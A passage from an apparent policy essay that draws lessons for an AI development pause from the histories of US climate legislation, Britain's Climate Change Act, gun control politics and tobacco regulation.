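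Mildenberger's theory explains the change over time less well. Coal-state Democrats and industrial unions had as much reason to resist in 1990 as in 2010, yet Congress voted by huge margins to put a price on the pollution that causes acid rain. Acid rain was an easier problem, because power plants could burn cleaner coal or install equipment that removed the sulfur. But the vote also shows that a bill's sponsor depends less on each holdout when a senator from the other party can replace that vote. By 2010, no Republican would vote for a climate bill, so every coal-state Democrat could demand concessions.

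The health insurance law passed the same Congress against the same united Republican opposition, so polarization alone can't explain why the climate bill failed. Skocpol emphasizes that supporters of the health law had a national network of unions, consumer groups and nurses who could answer the Tea Party in members' districts, while supporters of cap and trade had spent their effort on private bargaining with companies and on advertising. She also rejects the popular excuses that the recession made a climate law impossible and that Obama could have rescued it by trying harder. She gives less weight to another difference, which is that most Democratic members could expect the health law to help their own voters, while many could expect a carbon cap to raise their voters' electricity bills.

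Most likely, costs and divisions among Democrats were enough to defeat cap and trade in 2010, and polarization did most of its harm afterwards. Skocpol calls the defeat a watershed because supporters could not simply return with a better bill. They had lost the Republicans who might once have bargained, and the next major climate law, in 2022, passed without any Republican votes. This supports the warning that a party that turns against a cause stays against it for years. It only partly supports the claim that advocates can avoid this by staying quiet, since the cap-and-trade coalition had courted Republicans and business with great care.

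### Britain's cross-party law

Britain shows how far climate policy could go when the parties competed to support it. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, warned about greenhouse gases in a speech in September 1988, three months after Hansen's testimony. From 2005, the environmental group Friends of the Earth campaigned for a law requiring every future government to cut emissions. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, endorsed the idea to show that his party had changed. The Labour government did not want to look less green than the Conservatives, so it introduced a bill. The House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

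The Act required Britain to cut emissions 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050. It also created five-year limits on emissions and an independent committee to advise on them and report on progress. In 2019, a Conservative government under Theresa May raised the target to net zero, meaning that the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted. By 2023, emissions were about half their 1990 level. Not all of this fall was due to the Act, because Britain had been replacing coal with gas since the early 1990s.

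The agreement eventually broke down. In 2023, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak delayed a ban on new gasoline and diesel cars, saying that families should not bear unacceptable costs. Reform UK, to the right of the Conservatives, made opposition to net zero one of its main causes. In October 2025, the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the Act, which May called a catastrophic mistake. Labour, in government since 2024, still supported the Act.

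Seventeen years passed between the vote and a major party's promise of repeal, and a pause that lasted that long would satisfy many of its supporters. But the comparison makes the cross-party approach look better than it is. A British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass what it wants, so Labour could have passed the Act without any Conservatives. Conservative support made the law last longer, while in the United States a pause needs support from both parties just to get through the Senate.

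Britain's Climate Change Act also had the unusual political advantage of delayed costs. It set a target 42 years away and did not require anyone to buy a different car or boiler in 2008. Conservatives began to leave the agreement when governments started asking households to make those changes. A pause, by contrast, would take business from AI companies on its first day, and most of its benefit would be a disaster that never happened. Pause advocates could copy part of Britain's design by first passing a law that creates an expert body and a way to adjust the threshold, with the binding limit starting later. That might attract more votes, but it would not help if dangerous systems arrived before the limit took effect.

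### What carries over to AI

The politics of limiting AI are similar to those of limiting emissions. A few AI companies would lose a great deal from a pause, so they have strong reason to fight it, while the benefit would be spread over everyone, including people not yet born. One country's restraint does little good if the others carry on. Most people can't check claims about either danger themselves, so they rely on cues from their party, as *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes for climate.

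AI companies also have allies in both parties. Their super PACs support both, and construction unions, which usually side with Democrats, get work from data centers. The equivalent of an oil-state Democrat may be a Democrat from California or New York, where tech donors have already helped weaken AI bills. The events of 1993, as well as those of 2010, are therefore relevant to people who want one party to adopt the pause as its cause. A Democratic president with majorities in both chambers could still fail to pass a pause if a few Democrats opposed it.

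Business support seems to help only when it comes from companies whose opinion a party already cares about. By 2009 the climate campaign had prominent corporate allies, and Republican politicians ignored them. Unlike oil companies in the 1990s, several AI chief executives have called for a slowdown, but Trump's allies have treated the AI companies' warnings as self-serving.

AI is moving much faster than climate did. Cap and trade failed 22 years after Hansen's testimony, and voters took about a decade to split along party lines after Congress did. Voters could split over AI sooner, because AI is already in the news every day, while climate was out of the news for much of that decade. Republican opinion on climate also fell by 13 points in only two years once a president was pushing a bill. If voters split over AI as slowly as they did over climate, most of them might still agree when Congress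 has to decide. That would be some comfort to people who want a party to adopt the pause soon, but it would be risky to rely on it.

AI is also more visible than climate change was in 1988. Nobody can see carbon dioxide, and the worst effects of warming were then decades away, but more than a billion people use AI and can notice it improving. This might make warnings about AI more believable, although Republicans grew more doubtful about climate change as the scientific evidence became stronger, and Brulle and his colleagues found that severe weather had no significant effect on public concern. An AI accident might have more effect because investigators could trace it to a particular system, whereas no single storm proves that the climate has changed. But people who use AI every day also see what they would give up, and opponents of a pause would emphasize that loss.

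The most hopeful difference for anyone who wants Republican votes is that voters haven't settled into party lines on AI. Majorities of both parties think development is too fast, though most members of Congress with a known view already lean the way their party does. That looks more like climate in 1997 than in 2010. The Democratic White House then campaigned on climate, committed partisans moved apart, and the rest of the public followed over the next decade. Democrats don't hold the White House now, so the first president to campaign on AI risk could be a Republican, as Bush was on climate in 1988. But Republicans didn't stick to Bush's pledge for long, and Trump has not yet made one on AI.

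Climate campaigners also had some luck that a pause movement can't expect. From 2005 to 2023, American carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by roughly a fifth without a national cap, mostly because natural gas, wind and solar power became cheap enough that companies saved money by replacing coal. In AI, the company that builds the more capable system usually gains customers, so after a political defeat on the scale of 2010, competition would still push companies toward the outcome that pause advocates fear.

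## Gun control and the power of an intense minority

Congress gave up on the climate bill after voters had divided by party, but it has also rejected gun control measures that most voters in both parties say they want. On 17 April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the Senate voted on an amendment by Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican. The amendment would have extended the background checks that licensed dealers already had to run on buyers to sales at gun shows and on the internet, but not to other private sales, The Washington Times (2013) reported. In a poll finished three days before the vote, 86 percent of Americans supported such checks. The amendment needed 60 votes and failed with 54 in favor and 46 against. Ten years later, MPR News' *Poll* (2023) also found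 86 percent in favor of mandatory checks.

President Barack Obama asked after the vote how something could have "90% support and yet not happen". The filibuster is part of the answer, because a majority of senators voted yes. The 60-vote requirement also stopped gun-rights measures that day, including a proposal to let people carry concealed weapons across state lines, which failed with 57 votes, according to Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2013). But one might expect at least 60 of the 100 senators to vote for a measure with 86 percent support.

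Obama's explanation was that opponents "stay focused on this one issue during election time". Such opponents are an *intense minority*, a group that is smaller than the one it opposes but whose members are more likely to vote, give money and lobby on the issue.

### How 200 voters can outweigh 800

Take a senator from a state with 1,000 voters, of whom 800 favor background checks and 200 oppose them. Most of these people will choose a candidate for other reasons, such as the economy, whatever the senator does about guns. Only the voters who would switch candidates over background checks affect the senator's chances:

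| Supporters who would switch | Opponents who would switch | Safer vote for the senator |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of 800 = 16 | 20% of 200 = 40 | No, by 24 votes |
| 5% of 800 = 40 | 20% of 200 = 40 | No difference |
| 10% of 800 = 80 | 20% of 200 = 40 | Yes, by 40 votes |

Supporters outnumber opponents four to one, so the two sides balance when supporters are a quarter as likely to switch. In the first row supporters are only a tenth as likely to switch, so the opponents prevail with 20 percent of the voters.

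*Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2016) models this decision and includes what voters know, because people can't punish a vote they never heard about. If all 40 committed opponents know how the senator voted but only half of the 80 committed supporters do, the senator gains nothing by voting yes. In the model, a group's influence is its size multiplied by how much its members care, the share who know how the senator voted, and the share who are open to either candidate. A senator who wants to be re-elected sides with the minority whenever its influence is greater than the majority's.

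### What senators do before elections

The Senate is a good place to test this because a third of its seats are up every two years, so on any vote some senators are about to face voters and others have years to go. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) compares senators in the last two years of their six-year terms with senators in the first four. Democrats near an election were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to take the gun-rights side. The difference was about 10 points in comparisons of each senator's own votes at different times. Republicans, who mostly agreed with gun-rights voters already, showed no such shift.

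Tom Daschle, a South Dakota Democrat, is one of the paper's examples. He took the gun-control side on three votes in 1993 and 1995. In 1998, when he was running for re-election, he took the gun-rights side on two of four votes. In 1999, he took the gun-control side on all four votes.

Other results fit the model. Democrats who were retiring or held safe seats did not shift. Nor did Democrats from states with very few or very many subscribers to gun magazines, which the study used to estimate the number of gun-rights voters. Democrats can ignore these voters where they are few, and have to side with them all the time where they are numerous. The approach of an election made no difference on abortion, which has committed voters on both sides.

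The evidence for this pattern is limited. The 2016 version of the study used only 19 gun votes, and the 7-point difference between senators is small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence from comparing the same senators over time is stronger.

The effect is also too small to explain the 2013 defeat. The amendment failed mainly because nearly every Republican opposed it. Republicans voted 41 to 4 against it and Democrats voted 48 to 5 for it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*. One of the five Democrats, Majority Leader Harry Reid, supported the amendment but switched his vote so that he could bring it up again, according to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013). The other four came from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, and three of them held seats that were up in 2014, as the model would predict. But if all five had voted yes, the amendment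 would have had 59 votes, one short of passing.

### How gun rights found a party

Twenty years earlier, more Republicans would have supported it. The Brady Act of 1993, which required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers, needed Republican votes to pass the House. Seventy Democrats opposed it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 614*. So did Bernie Sanders, then an independent House member from Vermont, a rural state with many gun owners.

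| Vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Brady Act, House, 1993 | 72% | 33% |
| Manchin-Toomey amendment, Senate, 2013 | 91% | 9% |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, Senate, 2022 | 100% | 31% |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, House, 2022 | 100% | 7% |

The political scientist Matthew Lacombe traced the gun-rights side of this split in his book *Firepower*. *A Culmination and a Crossroads* (Lacombe 2021) summarizes how the National Rifle Association (NRA) spent decades using its magazine and shooting programs to make gun ownership part of how its members saw themselves. It also presented gun laws as attacks on their way of life. Members responded by voting and by writing letters that often used the exact words of the magazine's editorials, according to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research.

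The NRA was already successfully rousing its members against gun control bills in the 1930s, long before it allied with a party. Activists took over the organization at its 1977 meeting in Cincinnati, and in 1980 it endorsed Ronald Reagan for president. Its members appealed to Republican politicians because they were so active. As the alliance grew stronger, the NRA had less need to rouse its members against each bill, because Republican leaders often kept gun control off the agenda when they controlled any part of the federal government.

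The NRA's alliance with Republicans gives only limited support to the case for aligning the pause movement with one party. A pause movement would bring a party far fewer voters than the NRA did and ask it for much more. The NRA had millions of members and mostly wanted Congress to do nothing, which one party can usually ensure. When gun-rights supporters wanted a new national law on concealed weapons, they fell short of 60 votes in the Senate, just as gun-control supporters did with their own bills.

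The alliance also hurt the NRA. In Lacombe's account, when an organization that mobilizes people by warning of threats keeps winning, the threats become less believable. The NRA exaggerated the threats and widened its appeals from guns to a general culture war. By 2021, it was badly placed to recruit the many people who had bought their first gun in 2020, some of whom had marched in protests that it called mob rule.

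### Why gun control had no equivalent

Kristin Goss, another political scientist, studied the other side in *Disarmed* (2006). She estimated that all gun-control organizations together had 268,000 members in 2005, while the NRA had about 4 million. NRA members got a magazine, places to shoot and people to shoot with. *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*, also by Goss, points out that gun-control groups could offer only the cause. Foundations were wary of paying for it.

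Goss thinks the movement's early demand for national handgun bans was probably the most important reason for its weakness. In an interview with Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, she said lasting policy usually grows from state and local laws. By starting with a ban, campaigners frightened gun owners and helped push the NRA toward refusing any compromise, but they had no movement of their own to counter it.

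This comparison is uncomfortable for supporters of a pause, because a pause resembles a handgun ban much more than a background check. But a handgun ban threatens something millions of people already own, whereas a pause would leave existing AI products in use.

The message of protecting children brought in the most activists. Goss found that 60 percent of nearly 50 gun-control groups founded in the 1990s formed in direct response to a shooting involving young people. She also found that people who joined the Million Mom March in 2000 for children's safety were more likely than others to stay active for months. Parents worried about chatbots could be similarly committed, though perhaps to goals other than a pause.

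Gun control eventually became a Democratic cause, but for years the party did little about it. Many Democrats believed that Al Gore lost the 2000 presidential election because he supported gun control. When Democrats next held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, in 2009 and 2010, they passed no significant gun-control law, even though they had 60 senators for a few months. A party can be identified with an issue and still avoid it if its leaders think it loses them elections.

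### What passed anyway

Congress passed its first major gun-control law in almost three decades in June 2022, a month after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas. As The Trace (2022) describes it, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act tightened background checks for buyers under 21, kept guns from more people who had abused a dating partner, and clarified which sellers need a dealer's license. It also gave states $750 million for crisis programs, including "red flag" laws, which let courts take guns from people they judge dangerous.

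The law did not ban assault weapons, limit large magazines or require universal background checks. It also left out the narrower requirement that Manchin and Toomey had proposed nine years earlier, for checks on all gun-show and internet sales. Fortune (2022) reported that Steve Scalise, then the second-ranking House Republican, still called the law an effort to "slowly chip away" at gun rights. Opponents of a pause could say the same about even a mild AI testing law.

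Mitch McConnell, the Republican minority leader in the Senate, helped the bill by choosing John Cornyn of Texas to negotiate it, according to The Dispatch. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. Two of the 15 Republicans running for re-election that November voted yes, compared with 13 of the other 35. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that Republicans, too, fear gun-rights voters most when an election is near.

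Gun-rights groups also remember compromises for years. Cornyn did not face another primary until 2026, and these groups then promised to make it a referendum on his record of compromise. One of them called him "the most anti-gun Republican in Congress", according to a memo from Giffords, a gun-control group. Giffords argues in the memo that gun-rights groups have lost their influence over Republican nominations, but it has an interest in Republican senators believing this.

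### States as an outlet

With Congress blocked, gun-control groups turned to the states. One was Everytown for Gun Safety, which former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg helped found and fund. Fortune (2016) compared the approach to the campaign for same-sex marriage. By November 2016, 18 states and Washington, D.C., had expanded background checks, according to Jewish Journal's *Gun control measures expected to win in four states* (2016). Some state laws attracted little notice. Between 2004 and 2014, by Goss's count, 40 states passed about 80 laws on gun access for people with severe mental illness, and most of these laws tightened the rules. She said the NRA had quietly accepted state laws to keep guns from domestic abusers.

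Other states did the opposite. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied what state legislatures did after mass shootings from 1989 to 2014 and found that the laws that followed were more likely to loosen gun regulation than to tighten it, UCLA Anderson Review reports. Some legislators evidently concluded that more people should be able to carry a gun for protection. An AI disaster could divide people in the same way. After an AI-run cyberattack, for example, some legislators would want a pause and others better defensive AI as soon as possible.

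State laws would be a much poorer substitute for a national AI pause than for national gun control. A strict gun law does some good inside a state's borders, even though people bring in guns from elsewhere. If California banned the training of more powerful AI systems, companies could train them in Texas, and Californians would be in as much danger as before. Democratic states can still require testing and reporting from companies that do business there, as California and New York do. These requirements would give regulators experience, but also give companies another reason to ask Congress to override state laws.

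### What polls can show about intensity

The intense minority may not fully explain the defeat of gun control, because majority support is weaker than it looks in polls. In *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, the researcher Jonathan Robinson told Grossmann (2022) that he and his colleagues had estimated from surveys that 86 percent of Nevadans supported background checks, but a 2016 ballot measure on them got just over 50 percent of the vote. Maine voters rejected a similar measure the same day, though Washington State voters had approved one in 2014 by 59 to 41 percent, according to NRA-ILA (2023), the NRA's lobbying arm.

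An intense minority has less of an advantage in a referendum, because the 800 voters who would never switch candidates over guns can vote on guns directly. Its members may still be more likely to vote, and they may run a better campaign. But Robinson's team compared more than 200 ballot measures with surveys and found that large survey majorities also shrank at the ballot box on conservative proposals, such as requiring parents' consent for a minor's abortion. In experiments, support fell when the question made clear that a yes vote would change the law. This effect explained only part of the gap between surveys and votes.

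Support for an AI pause could shrink in the same way once voters saw a specific bill. Opponents of data centers, by contrast, have won nearly all their local votes, perhaps because they asked people to keep their towns as they were. Pause campaigners might do better if they presented their proposal as keeping AI roughly as it is.

It is also hard to measure how strongly people feel in a poll. Pollsters often ask whether people would vote only for a candidate who shares their view. In October 2017, Gallup found that 30 percent of gun owners and 20 percent of non-owners said this about guns. If 30 of every 100 voters own a gun, 9 are single-issue owners and 14 are single-issue non-owners. PRRI's *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted* later found that Republicans and Democrats gave this answer about equally often, at 41 and 40 percent. From these figures, it is hard to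 see why senators would fear one side more than the other.

A loyal Democrat who favors gun control can honestly say she would vote only for a candidate who agrees with her on the issue, because every candidate she would consider already does. Senators care about voters who would desert their usual party over the issue, and about whether those voters know how the senator voted, but the question doesn't measure either.

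Asking people what they have done is more informative. In a 2017 survey, Oliphant and Gramlich found that 22 percent of people who wanted looser gun laws had ever contacted an official about gun policy, compared with 15 percent of those who wanted stricter ones. Among gun owners, 28 percent had given money to a group that takes a position on guns, versus 10 percent of other people. But more people want stricter laws than looser ones, so officials may still hear from more supporters of stricter laws in total.

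Asking people to name the country's most important problem can miss an intense minority. In January 2013, a month after Sandy Hook, only 4 percent of Americans named guns. The pollster Ashley Koning told KANW (2024) that gun control usually doesn't make the list of voters' top issues, although some who name crime or violence may mean gun control. So AI could have single-issue voters even though it came last in a post-election poll. The poll suggests that there are few of them and doesn't show which side they are on.

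### Who has the intense minority on AI

The AI industry has the money of a powerful lobby but not the voters. Few people outside a handful of districts would change their vote to protect an AI company. Goss made the same point about cigarette makers, which were rich but had no "riled-up base" of smokers to send to legislators' offices. Bouton and colleagues argue that gun-rights groups have the voters but far less money, with lobbying on guns costing about 2 percent as much as lobbying on finance or health.

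Money can partly make up for this by changing the votes of people who don't care about AI. Suppose that in the state with 1,000 voters, 10 would switch to a senator who backed a pause and nobody would switch away over it. AI companies could still make backing a pause a losing position by paying for ads about crime or taxes that turned 11 other voters against the senator. But the companies would have to keep paying for ads, whereas the NRA could count on its members at every election.

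Pause activists care enough to be an intense minority, but there are probably too few of them to worry most senators. Environmental politics suggests what they could expect if their numbers grew. Bouton and colleagues describe the environment as an issue with committed voters on the green side and no single-issue voters on the other, which is the position pause activists would like to be in. Republican senators voted for environmental measures more often as elections approached, but only by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points, far too little to save the climate bill.

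In the AI dispute, opponents of data centers most resemble the NRA's members. They have something of their own to defend, meet at local hearings, and vote, though it is unclear how many would support a pause.

Opponents of a pause could also gain committed voters, since some people are strongly attached to the AI they use. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Opponents could wrongly tell these people that a pause would take away the systems they already have. Similarly, in 2013 the NRA warned gun owners that background checks would lead to a national gun registry, although the Manchin-Toomey amendment prohibited one.

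## Tobacco control without a full party split

Opponents of smoking eventually won a major federal law with broad support from both parties, which gun-control groups have rarely done. On 11 June 2009, the Senate voted 79 to 17 to pass the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Of the 39 Republicans who voted, 23 supported the bill, according to ProPublica. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, also supported it.

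But this was 45 years after the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The share of American adults who smoked had already halved before the Act could have any effect, from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 21 percent in 2009. Most of that decline was due to lawsuits, local and state laws, taxes and changing social norms.

### How the companies sold doubt

The cigarette companies began preparing for this fight a decade before the Surgeon General's report. According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of nearly all the big manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the mounting evidence against their product. They turned to John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them to fund science instead of shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*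 (2024). In 1954 they set up a research committee, which they used to promote skeptics and keep the link between smoking and disease looking unsettled. The phrase "Doubt is our product" appears in a 1969 memo from the files of Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker.

The companies only had to make it seem that experts disagreed, not win the scientific argument. Smokers could then put off quitting, and legislators could ask for more research.

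Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced this strategy in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, which Teagarden (2018) summarizes. The industry recruited scientists such as Frederick Seitz, a physicist who knew almost nothing about smoking research but had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Seitz and a few others with similar backgrounds went on to dispute the evidence on other dangers, including global warming. Oreskes and Conway think these scientists mainly wanted to defend free markets, which the scientists believed regulation threatened. Yet Republicans ended up almost united against climate bills and divided over the tobacco bill, so a doubt campaign alone can't be enough to split the parties.

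Doubt about AI risk might be easier to spread than doubt about the harms of smoking. Researchers in the 1950s could compare lung cancer deaths among smokers and nonsmokers, but nobody can count deaths from a loss of control that hasn't happened, and experts sincerely disagree about how likely it is. But several heads of AI companies have publicly warned of the danger, which makes the danger harder for their industry to deny.

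Campaigners can also make doubt less useful to AI companies by drafting a pause that lasts until developers show that their systems are safe. Unresolved questions would then keep the pause in place, whereas they would help the companies if the government had to prove harm before limiting AI. Opponents would still benefit from doubt while Congress was deciding whether to pass the law.

### Early laws that helped the industry

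Congress responded to the Surgeon General's report in 1965 by requiring a health warning on cigarette packs. The same law barred states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising and helped the companies argue in court that smokers knew the risk. In 1970, Congress took cigarette advertising off television and radio. Until then, stations that carried the ads had to give free time to antismoking messages. According to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), these messages affected the public more than the ads did. The ban ended the free messages, and the companies advertised elsewhere.

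The paper is a critique by opponents of the tobacco industry, including Sharon Eubanks, who had led the federal government's racketeering case against the companies. But its warning about the 1965 law is relevant to AI. A weak national rule can do harm if it prevents states from passing stronger ones, and AI companies have been asking Congress to override state laws. The paper's one clear example of success in Congress is the ban on smoking on airline flights, which passed despite fierce opposition from the tobacco industry. The ban began with short flights in 1988 and covered all flights to and from the United States by 2000.

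### Cities went first

Campaigners made faster progress locally. In 1975, Minnesota passed a law on smoking in public places, and several California cities did so around the same time. California activists then tried twice to pass a statewide law by ballot initiative but lost to a well-funded industry campaign. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (2018), a campaign group, says the movement learned "the hard way" to work locally. The National Cancer Institute's *Major Local Tobacco Control Ordinances in the United States* (1993) reports that by 1993 hundreds of cities and counties had passed tobacco control laws, which had been almost unheard of ten years earlier.

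One likely reason is that the industry could concentrate its money on a single statewide vote but had trouble fighting in hundreds of council meetings at once. From 1985, it responded by encouraging state legislatures to forbid cities from passing stricter rules than the state's own, and many did so in the 1990s.

### The McCain bill and the settlement

States also sued the tobacco companies to recover what the states had spent on treating sick smokers. In June 1997, the industry and 40 states agreed that the companies would pay $369 billion over 25 years and limit their advertising in return for immunity from most lawsuits. Only Congress could grant that immunity, so the deal needed a federal law.

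John McCain, an Arizona Republican, took charge of the legislation in the Senate. His version was much tougher on the companies, replacing immunity with an annual cap on what they could owe in lawsuits and adding a tax of $1.10 a pack. The companies withdrew their support and spent $50 million on advertisements calling the bill a huge tax increase. Senators then removed the cap and added unrelated measures, including a tax cut for married couples, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*. By the end, health groups complained that the amendments took money from the fight against teenage smoking, and conservatives complained about the cost.

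On 9 June 1998, every Republican present voted against ending debate, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*. Eight days later, 14 Republicans voted to end it, but the motion got 57 votes and needed 60. The two Democrats who voted against ending debate both times came from Kentucky and Virginia, which grow tobacco. Democrats immediately tried to turn the defeat into a campaign issue. Senator Edward Kennedy said the fingerprints of the tobacco industry and the Republican Party were "all over this vote", California Healthline reported.

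In November 1998, without waiting for Congress to try again, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest tobacco companies, which had to pay $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The agreement restricted advertising and closed three of the industry's research bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes. The companies raised cigarette prices to cover the payments, which discouraged smoking much as a tax would have.

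The lawsuits also forced the companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. These helped the federal government win its racketeering case in 2006, when a judge identified 145 acts of racketeering. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022) reports that the companies then appealed for 11 years before they began publishing the court-ordered corrective statements.

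### How far the parties divided

In votes on 49 tobacco-related bills from 1997 to 2000, Republicans in Congress took the industry's side 73 percent of the time and Democrats 23 percent, according to a study of 527 members, *Where there's smoke there's money* (Luke and Krauss, 2004). Historians of tobacco policy often say that region and money mattered more than party, because legislators of both parties protected tobacco farmers and took the industry's donations, but by the late 1990s this was only partly true.

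Members who got more money from tobacco companies were more likely to vote with them, even after the researchers accounted for party, home state and tobacco farming. Senate Republicans had received an average of about $22,000 since 1993, and Senate Democrats about $6,000. The link between money and votes was stronger among Democrats, for whom each additional $10,000 was associated with a 9.8 percent higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote, compared with 3.5 percent for Republicans. This may be because many Republicans would have voted with the industry anyway. Companies also tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so the study can't show how many votes the money changed.

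*Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000* (Wright, 2004) found instead that members' general views on business and regulation explained the industry's success better than its donations or the votes of tobacco-state members did. Donations seemed to influence votes only on farm policy. The two studies may disagree partly because Luke and Krauss accounted for each member's party but not for how conservative the member was. If Wright is correct, the fight over tobacco was closer to an ordinary left-right dispute than its reputation suggests.

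Both region and ideology seem to have shaped the 2009 vote. Of the 17 senators who voted no, nine were among the ten senators from Georgia, Kentucky, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee, all tobacco-growing states. Kay Hagan of North Carolina, the only Democrat against the bill, led the opposition with Richard Burr, the state's Republican senator, The Washington Times reported. The other eight votes against the bill came from Republicans in states with little or no tobacco to protect, such as Utah and Oklahoma, who probably disliked the regulation itself.

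Three-quarters of Republican senators voted to keep the McCain bill from a final vote, and Democrats then campaigned against them on it, yet most Republicans supported the 2009 Act. This is some evidence that a party's hostility to a cause need not last for decades. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the two bills were very different. The 2009 Act had no large cigarette tax and had the support of the industry's biggest company.

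### The price of Philip Morris's support

Philip Morris had been seeking FDA regulation for years. A bill it supported failed in the House in 2004 and came back in 2005. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reports that the company's market research found 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe. As the market leader, Philip Morris also stood to gain from rules that made it harder for rivals to catch up. Its competitors opposed the bill, according to PBS's *Senate Votes to Give Regulators New Powers Over Tobacco*.

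In return, the company got a law it could accept. The Act let the FDA reduce nicotine but not to zero, and prohibited the agency from banning cigarettes. Products on the market by February 2007 did not need the agency's approval. Tobacco companies and growers got three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Glantz and colleagues found this especially worrying because industry members of an earlier government group had worked to block research on the health effects of cigarettes.

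Glantz and colleagues also argue that health groups had negotiated these terms when Republicans seemed likely to govern for years, and should have demanded more after Democrats won in 2008. The groups may have had some room to do so. The bill got 67 votes to end debate, seven more than it needed, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 111th Congress* (2009). But with two Democrats absent and Hagan opposed, only 56 senators on the Democratic side were available, so the bill needed at least four Republicans, and a harsher version could have lost their support.

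The Act has lasted, and Congress strengthened federal tobacco law in December 2019 by raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky was a leading sponsor of the change, and Trump signed it. But the concessions that helped the 2009 Act pass probably also helped it last, because they gave Philip Morris little reason to seek its repeal. An AI law on the same pattern could be popular and durable, but it would rule out a pause. It would let an agency set standards for testing and selling AI while forbidding the agency to stop companies from developing more powerful systems.

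### Bans on selling cigarettes

The closest thing to a pause in tobacco policy is a ban on sales, and bans have a poor record. Sixteen states banned cigarette sales in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, and all had repealed their bans by 1927. *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts* (McDaniel and Malone, 2020) found 22 proposals for new bans between 1969 and 2020, most of which failed. In 2014, the board of health in Westminster, Massachusetts, proposed a ban that would have affected eight shops. The board ended a public hearing after 23 minutes because of the crowd's behavior. Police escorted its members out, and residents started a campaign to remove two of them from the board.

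Health groups also usually opposed these bans, saying there was no evidence for them. When North Dakota legislators considered one in 2003, a committee voted 9 to 4 to recommend it, reportedly out of frustration with health groups that had testified against it. The bill then failed 88 to 4. Health groups began to support bans only in 2019, when Beverly Hills became the first American city this century to pass one.

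Although a pause would leave existing AI products on sale, its advocates could face similar resistance from AI safety groups that want testing laws and worry that a more extreme demand will lose them votes.

### Which routes could deliver a pause

Tobacco control could succeed gradually because every smoker who quit was healthier for it, whatever other smokers did. Partial compliance with a pause would help much less, because a single company that kept building more powerful systems could create the danger for everyone.

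Lawsuits are probably the closest thing to a way around Congress. The Master Settlement Agreement put binding restrictions on four large tobacco companies without a federal law, and only a few companies build the most powerful AI. In principle, states could sue these AI companies and settle in exchange for a limit on training. But the states had a strong case against the tobacco companies, with decades of medical bills and documents showing deception. It would be much harder to claim damages for a disaster that hasn't happened. The threat of damages also does more to discourage releasing a dangerous system than building one, because a system that stays inside the company can't injure customers.

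A settlement also binds only the companies that sign it. After the tobacco settlement, states passed laws requiring other cigarette makers to set money aside for future claims, so that they couldn't easily undercut the companies that had settled. This worked because those manufacturers wanted to sell cigarettes in the states. An AI developer in China with no American customers could ignore a similar law. A lawsuit might help the case for a pause most by uncovering documents. If they showed that companies had hidden alarming test results, Congress would find it harder to do nothing.

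Taxes reduced smoking because people, especially teenagers, buy fewer cigarettes when the price goes up. A tax on the computing power used to train AI would make training more expensive, but a company that expected enormous profits might pay it anyway. Congress could effectively impose a pause by taxing computing power above a certain amount so heavily that nobody would exceed it. But if Congress used reconciliation to pass the tax, senators could challenge any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and a tax meant to stop the activity it taxes would be an obvious target.

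Local laws are much less promising. A smoking ban in a restaurant protects the people inside it, but a company can build a blocked data center elsewhere. Social disapproval would not have the same effect on AI as it had on smoking. Smokers quit partly because their friends and coworkers disapproved, and every one who quit was a lost customer. People who disapprove of AI can stop using it, but a company can keep training stronger systems as long as investors will pay. Disapproval might have more effect among the researchers who build these systems, since there are far fewer of them and companies would struggle to replace them.

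## How the Inflation Reduction Act passed on one party's votes

Tobacco control needed Republican votes to pass the Senate in 2009. In 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without any. By then the parties were about as divided on climate as on any issue, so the law is the best evidence that a cause can succeed after one party has adopted it and the other has turned against it. But the law mostly gave out money and restricted very little, whereas a pause would restrict AI development.

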